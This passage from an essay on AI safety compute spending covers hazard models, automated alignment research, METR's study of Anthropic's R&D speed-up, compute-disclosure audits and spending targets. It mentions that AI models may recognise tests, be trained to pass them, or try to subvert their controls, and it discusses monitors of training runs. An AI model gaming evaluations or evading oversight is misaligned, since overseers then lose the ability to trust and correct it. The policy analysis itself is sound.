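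| Safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | Half | Assumed |

In the model, a regulator wants to lower the chance of catastrophe without customers losing more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period. If customers give up compute for safety at a constant rate, safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Shifting more of that compute to the early part of the period lowers the chance to 51%, because knowledge gained earlier reduces more of the remaining hazard. Under that plan, safety's share starts at more than a third of all compute and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint.

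In the lower case, the same approach reduces the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−*H*, where *H* is now the total hazard over the whole period. *H* falls by nearly half in both cases, so this is the same result with a different starting point.

These percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from observations of what safety research does. Gan chose the 0.086 so that a year's pause would lower the danger as much as the AI Futures Project's example implied. That choice assumes safety research is productive, so the model can't be evidence that it is. The results also depend on the assumption that the danger ends when the period does. In a version where the danger continues, a fixed split of compute under the same limit on customers' losses leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

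The model is more useful for deciding where extra safety compute should come from. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up but also keeps the company at each dangerous level for longer. In Gan's main case, the gain in safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, and a unit of safety compute taken from capability research cuts 25% more hazard than one taken from customers. But slowing capability research also makes customers wait longer for the finished model and for the chips that the research will free up when it ends.

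Gan uses a funding threshold to compare these effects. If customers could use more than 63.5% of all compute once capability research finishes, they would lose so much from the delay that all the extra safety compute should come from their current share. If they could use less, some should also come from capability research.

The threshold is sensitive to assumptions that nobody has tested. It falls to 38% if safety research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes. It rises to 240% if the value of extra service to customers declines faster than Gan assumes, which means capability research should contribute compute regardless of how much customers could use. Capability research should also contribute regardless of customer demand if it starts with more than 64% of compute. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other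 than paying customers, and Gan concludes that Anthropic should free compute for extra safety by slowing capability research. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research could be below 64%.

Gan also tested what a regulator loses by fixing the split before knowing how safety research works. At the same 11.5% limit, uncertainty about the productivity of safety research added at most 0.15 percentage points to catastrophe risk in the versions where that research did not advance capability. Where it did, the increase reached 5.9 points if customers could use all the freed compute, because the regulator could have required more safety work than it realised. If that is right, learning how much safety research also improves capability would be more useful than estimating its productivity precisely.

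### Models of competing developers

In Gan's model, the company obeys its regulator, and a 12-month limit on delay represents pressure from rivals. An earlier paper by Jensen, Trager and colleagues, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), models competing developers who choose how to split the compute they buy between safety and performance. It examines whether cheaper compute would make AI safer, and the answer depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with compute. Suppose cheaper compute lets a developer cut risk by 20% through more safety research, but competition leads it to build a stronger model that raises risk by 30%. Risk would then rise by 4% overall (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), despite the additional safety research.

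Surprisingly, the model also implies that under many assumptions it is better to subsidise the developer that worries less about disaster, because the more cautious one will sacrifice less safety to keep up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) studies why developers race, and separates the effects of impatience, danger to others and the prize for finishing first. These models explain why a developer might spend too little on safety, but applying them to a real company would still require measuring how quickly safety improves with compute.

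### Experiments with automated researchers

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from research by AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, reading earlier papers, proposing methods, training the model and sharing their results. Each method could use about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip.

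Chen and colleagues measured each fault with three to five benchmarks and scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or instruction-following. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

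For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. The $130 excludes the cost of the chips used for training.

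The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could test a method and improve it, while the researchers submitted an idea without seeing any results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. The scoring put untested ideas at a further disadvantage, because a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve any one of the benchmarks. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

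The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much shared knowledge helps. When the researchers removed the agents' review of earlier papers on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Stopping the agents from reading one another's results lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be chance, but they fit Griliches's point that research depends on a common pool of knowledge. The main experiment can't show how well compute substitutes for research labour, because every method had the same chip and about the same training time.

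Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults with only about 2,400 training examples. The released model scored 72%. This suggests that the return on effort can be high when researchers know which faults they want to fix and can measure them. However, the agents had optimised for that audit, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive long training on other tasks.

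Researchers often have to choose a project before any benchmark can show whether it will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could make such choices by showing them 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. The margin of error for each model was about ten percentage points, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

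People also found the choice difficult. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement reached 77% after Baig and colleagues had them talk through their disagreements and then kept only confident judgements about pairs with clearly different scores. Experts often disagree about which projects are worth doing, so their opinions would be a poor measure of output for most safety research.

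### What inside access can and can't settle

A small team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up R&D at Anthropic. The team had unusually good access, reviewing internal data on model performance, compute and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

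Anthropic and METR had already differed over how much AI had sped up the company's research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was considerable but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

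METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

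A production function shows how much this choice matters. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would have been 1.2 times its old level, so AI multiplied it by about 1.67. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, each researcher must have become about 2.5 times as productive, which is Kwa's central estimate. If the pace rose to 1.4 times its old level instead of doubling, the same calculation gives about 1.6 times, which matches an estimate by Greenblatt that Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Both results assume that the 80% figure is right.

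Other methods have not settled the question. Anthropic's staff said one model made them four times as productive, but METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. A controlled experiment should have been more reliable, but METR (2026) had trouble running one because many software developers refused to work without AI. Their refusal probably made the measured benefit of AI too small.

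Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgement either. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen it. METR at least had benchmarks that tracked capability over time. Estimating *b* for safety research would require similar access at several companies and a measure of hazard that those companies could agree on.

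## Could reported safety spending be verified, and would a spending target be gamed?

Anthropic calculated its 6% figure itself, and OpenAI never explained how to count its 20%. Someone outside the company would have to check figures like these before a regulator or a competitor could rely on them. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a way to do that, called verified compute allocation disclosures. They mainly want to limit compute for capability research, so a figure for safety would be a by-product.

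### From a chip log to a published figure

The company would start by logging every workload with its chip-hours, the type of chip and the time it ran. For an R&D job, the log would also record the owner, code, datasets, and links to any AI agents that started the job or that the job started. For customer traffic and the company's own use of its models, the log would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the output feeds into training. The company would also keep transcripts, unless it has promised the customer not to retain data.

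Next, the company would convert chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. This conversion can greatly change the result. Suppose safety researchers use 100 hours on old chips and everyone else uses 900 hours on new ones. Safety's share is 10% by raw hours. But if a new chip does the work of four old ones, the 900 hours equal 3,600 old-chip hours, and safety's share is 100 ÷ 3,700, or 2.7%. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

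AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the workloads into capability work and everything else. Capability work would include safety work that also improves capability. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, counting spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Without that estimate, an auditor couldn't reconcile the log with the company's chip count, and a hidden training run could pass for idle chips.

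Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two made-up allocations, one for a company developing AI at full speed and one for a company that has moved compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
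| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

At full speed, other R&D is 4 of the 68 units of R&D, or 5.9%. This happens to be close to Anthropic's figure, but the two aren't equivalent, because other R&D leaves out joint work and would include research unrelated to safety or capability.

The company might publish this breakdown every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capability projects, chosen at random so that a project using twice as much compute is twice as likely to appear. An independent auditor would verify the whole disclosure, and the company would include any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

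### Hidden compute and wrong labels

Lifland (2026) says in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor must confirm both that the logged compute was used as the company claims and that no compute is missing from the log.

The second is difficult because AI research can be done on other people's chips. A company could have an outside firm run its experiments, or use a competitor's model for its own research. Lifland also describes a version in which customers use the company's own model to produce research that the company then obtains. This would appear in the log only as customer traffic, and if the customer had an agreement that the company keeps no data, there would be no transcript to read.

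Mislabeling is the other main loophole. Dean and Larsen note that both mislabeling and the use of external compute can happen without explicit deception. A researcher whose experiment might count as either safety or capability work can choose the more convenient label. They propose that companies explicitly state that they are doing neither, which might at least make executives check before signing. This wouldn't stop executives from lying, or staff from conspiring without executives' knowledge.

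A company can inflate its reported safety share far more by mislabelling compute than by hiding it. Suppose a company spends 4% of its compute on safety and hides capability work that uses another 6%. It would report a safety share of 4 ÷ 94, or 4.3%. If it labelled that capability work as safety, it would report 10%.

### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic scheme would not hold up against companies under pressure to slow down, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. They don't specify in their summary what the 6% is a percentage of, which matters a lot for safety spending. The table uses the full-speed company, which allocates 4% to other R&D, and assumes the whole error comes from confusing other R&D with capability R&D.

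| If the 6% is a share of | Possible error, in points of all compute | A true 4% could appear as |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6 | 0–10% |
| Capability R&D | 3.8 | 0.2–7.8% |
| Other R&D | 0.24 | 3.8–4.2% |

The first reading seems the most natural, since the disclosure divides up all of a company's compute. Under that reading, the disclosure would be accurate enough to confirm the slowdown in Dean and Larsen's example, where capability's share falls from 66% to 20% (counting the customer traffic that feeds into training). It would be much less reliable for checking the 15% cap they discuss, because a company using 21% could appear to comply. It could not show whether a company had doubled its safety share from 4% to 8%.

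A constant error in reported safety spending would do less damage than a changing one, because the trend would still be right if a company overstated its safety share by three points in every report. But a company that has promised to raise that share has a reason to let the overstatement grow, so the error would probably change just when people were relying on the trend.

The sample of 30 projects could give a much sharper answer, because it tests the small category directly. If a fraction *f* of the compute labelled as non-capability is really capability work, the chance that at least one such project turns up is

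$$1 - (1-f)^{30}$$

A random sample of 30 projects has a 79% chance of including at least one mislabelled project if 5% of the category is mislabelled, and a 96% chance if 10% is. To inflate a true 4% to 6%, a company would have to mislabel a third of the category, and the sample would almost certainly include some of it. If the auditor finds three mislabelled projects among the 30, the true fraction is probably between 2% and 27%, so a reported 4% would be too high by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. A sample of 300 with the same error rate would narrow this to roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points.

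These figures assume that the auditor recognises a mislabelled project, but an auditor with a short description may not be able to. If the auditor recognised only one in five, the chance of catching at least one when *f* is 10% would fall from 96% to 45%. More samples would help with missed projects, but not with disagreements about the label. For example, two honest experts could read all the code for a reward hacking fix and still disagree about how to label it.

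Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. The logging looks feasible, and the sampling is a good idea that a company could adopt now. The claim about accuracy under pressure most needs a trial, in which people inside a company try to sneak work past the auditor.

### Who could check today

METR is in the best position to check a safety share. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff have access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's, and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to make public. But when Anthropic redacted parts of the October study of research speed, METR could still disclose the redactions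 and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

That might be enough. Anthropic has already published the 6%, so METR could say whether its own count matched without revealing anything new about the company's compute. But METR's job there is to assess risk, and nobody has announced an audit of safety spending.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and the company then signed up Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems as the subjects of their work, but not budgets.

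Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. The team may explain publicly what limits they worked under. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They will see a handful of models and many transcripts, and can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

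Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which of its access requests OpenAI approved or declined, so if it asked for the compute records behind the alignment tests, the public would at least learn whether OpenAI had refused.

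Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the pledge remains unmet.

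Those restrictions would hamper an audit of spending more than they hamper a test of a model. An evaluator can test a model without anyone's help, but an auditor could often learn what an experiment was really for most quickly by asking the person who ran it or reading what the team wrote at the time. Under Apollo Research's terms, as NPR describes them, an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list can't have a substantive conversation with the assessors until OpenAI has been told. An engineer who thought a capability project had been counted as safety work might well keep quiet.

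### Staff time and other records

Compute logs would also miss most of the labour. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI takes over AI research, and several would fill this gap. Companies would record how many researchers they have, how they spend their time, how compute is distributed, and what share of R&D spending goes to capital (mainly compute) rather than people.

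Time records would capture the work of engineers who spend a quarter of their week on refusals but aren't counted as safety staff. Chan and colleagues expect these records to take somewhat more work than the other three, and suggest that outside organisations build the time-tracking software. But people fill in timesheets from memory, and their managers may want them to report particular figures.

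A count of safety staff leaves out spending on compute. If two thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 was for R&D, compute made up about 61% of its R&D spending. As that share rises, a headcount covers less of the safety effort.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies give governments confidential reports of information they won't publish, perhaps to be released only as industry totals. These totals would show whether safety effort was keeping up with capability spending across the industry, but they would hide any company that was doing very little. Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. If it doesn't, safety could account for a shrinking share of research progress even if its share of spending stayed constant.

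### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, how they use outside assessors, and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow it. The law sets no minimum for safety staff, spending or compute, and doesn't require companies to report any of them.

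Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first put their compute disclosures in this framework, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about following it. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic spent about that much on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Dean and Larsen would want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to somewhere with real liability, such as financial statements.

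The European Union comes closer to regulating safety resources. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree that their management bodies will oversee the resources given to staff who manage systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models). These resources, which include people, money, access to information and compute, must be appropriate to the risks.

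This at least makes safety resources a matter for a company's leaders. But the code sets no number for "appropriate" and no common rule for joint work. A regulator could probably object to a company that gave its risk team three people and no chips, but would have much more trouble showing that 6% of R&D compute was too little.

### Proposals for a minimum share

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. This broad category would presumably cover work on bias and fairness as well as catastrophic risk. The AI Futures Project suggested a much lower starting point, about 5% of compute, but would count only research that the company publishes.

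A more recent proposal ties the minimum to model capability. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, would require a quarter of compute to go to safety once a model reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of a plant's capital cost.

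ptd gets the threshold of 205 by comparing the $700 billion in damage from Chernobyl with the $3–6 billion from what ptd considers arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. Chernobyl did 117 to 233 times as much damage, which is about seven to eight doublings. ptd assumes that the danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. The strongest public model at the time of the attack scored 169, which would put the threshold between 203 and 208.

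ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison also runs into the joint-cost problem, since a containment building is easier to separate from a power station than honesty training is from a model. What the proposal does get right, I​ think most readers would agree, is the trigger. A company may find it easier to promise a quarter of its compute for a model it hasn't built yet than to give up the chips now.

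The proposed percentages are hard to compare because they have different denominators. If R&D takes two thirds of a company's compute, a quarter of all compute is more than a third of R&D compute, because the first is 25% of the total and the second is 22%. Assuming Anthropic used roughly $500 million of R&D compute a week in July 2026, a minimum of one third of R&D compute would have raised the amount going to safety from about $30 million to $167 million a week.

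### The case for targeting inputs

Input targets can take effect before anyone knows the results of the research. An auditor could report on a company's compute within weeks, while it may take years to learn whether research on controlling future systems is useful. A regulator also doesn't have to know which research will work. A higher safety share may also slow capability research by drawing money from it, which some supporters would count as a benefit in itself.

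Spending commitments are also hard to postpone if each reporting period has its own target. OpenAI's 20% pledge covered four years, which let the company put off the spending while telling its researchers that the promise still stood. A quarterly minimum would have given the Superalignment team a specific target to cite when managers turned down its requests for chips. But research needs vary from quarter to quarter. A minimum averaged over a year would leave room for a large experiment without letting a company delay all its spending until the end of a multiyear pledge.

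In Gan's model, committing early to spend a constant share on safety has little downside even when the productivity of safety research is uncertain, which weakens that uncertainty as an objection to a spending target. The exception is when safety work also advances capability. Much of it does, and this overlap also makes a target easy to meet on paper.

The company described earlier has 5 units of safety-only work, 15 units of joint work and 80 units of capability work. To meet a one-third minimum under the strict rule, it would have to move more than 28 units into safety-only research. Under the inclusive rule, it is already at 20% and could reach the minimum in an afternoon by finding a plausible safety benefit in another 13 or 14 units of capability work.

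### How much relabelling to expect

Economists have measured how companies in China responded when the government rewarded them for reaching a spending ratio. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) studies a programme that cut a firm's corporate tax rate, from 25% to 15% after a 2008 reform, if it spent a large enough share of its sales on R&D. The thresholds were 6% for small firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

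The tax saving could be much larger than the extra research spending. A firm with sales of 100 million yuan and R&D spending of 3 million had to report only another 1 million to reach its 4% threshold. If its taxable profits were 20 million yuan, the lower tax rate would then save it 2 million a year.

In tax records, the economists found suspiciously many firms reporting R&D just above their threshold and too few just below. Firms could have produced this pattern by relabelling other expenses or by increasing their research only until they qualified. But Chinese firms recorded R&D as part of their administrative expenses, and the firms just above the threshold had unusually low administrative expenses of other kinds. Some had evidently relabelled ordinary office costs as research.

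To estimate how much firms relabelled, Zhao Chen and colleagues modelled a firm that can reach the threshold by doing more research, relabelling, or both. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D. The programme still got firms to do more research, which made them more productive. Doubling R&D raised productivity by an estimated 9%. Because the 24.2% is a share of all reported R&D, relabelling must have made up a larger share of the increase the programme caused.

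If a company reported meeting a one-third minimum for AI safety spending, but a quarter of the reported figure were false, the true share would be about 25%, still four times Anthropic's 6%. A target can therefore raise safety spending a great deal even if companies game it heavily, which is the best reply to people who dismiss targets for that reason.

Relabeling could be a bigger problem at AI companies than it was at Chinese manufacturers. A manufacturer could relabel only its administrative spending as research, and an inspector who looked closely could tell the two apart. An AI company has far more work that could honestly be classed as either safety or non-safety. But Chinese officials had to deal with a great many firms, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an auditor could examine each of them for months.

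Zhao Chen and colleagues also found that a threshold works better than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common. One reason is that a firm gains nothing from relabelling more once it has qualified, whereas under a credit it gains from every yuan it relabels. The equivalent for AI would be a fixed minimum share for safety rather than a subsidy for each chip-hour that a company calls safety.

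### Waste and neglect of results

A company that labels its spending honestly could still meet a spending target with poor safety work. The easiest way to use more compute on safety is to run larger experiments, even without a good reason to. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on unfiltered data was much easier to jailbreak than one trained on a filtered set about a twelfth the size. A compute target would still give a company roughly twelve times as much credit for using the unfiltered data.

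A small team might also run out of uses for its extra chips, and a company that tried to hire more people to use them would be competing for staff with every other company under the same rule. Phasing in the minimum over a few years would help. Letting a company put whatever it can't use well toward outside research would also help, although sending chips to a university is only worthwhile if the university has access to models worth studying.

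### Requirements on results

A regulator could instead require results, for example that experts need at least a certain number of hours to jailbreak a model for help with biological weapons. The company would then have a strong incentive to find the cheapest method that works, and the regulator would not need a rule for joint costs. This approach suits problems that people can already test for. Economists usually favour it for pollution, where inspectors can measure emissions.

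A model's behaviour is harder to measure than smoke, because developers can train a model to pass a particular test and the model may recognise when it is being tested. Some of the most serious harms have never occurred, so there is no rate to measure. A requirement based only on results would also give a company no reason to fund research that will help only with models several generations away. Encouraging that research is the clearest advantage of a spending target.

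Some requirements, such as OpenAI's monitoring rule for its most capable models, fall between the two because they specify an activity. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would link every monitoring job to the workloads it watches, so an auditor could list the runs that had no monitor. That is much easier than deciding whether the company spent 4% or 5% on safety. The auditor would still need to check how well the monitors worked, and could do so by planting examples of bad behaviour in the runs and counting how many set off an alarm.
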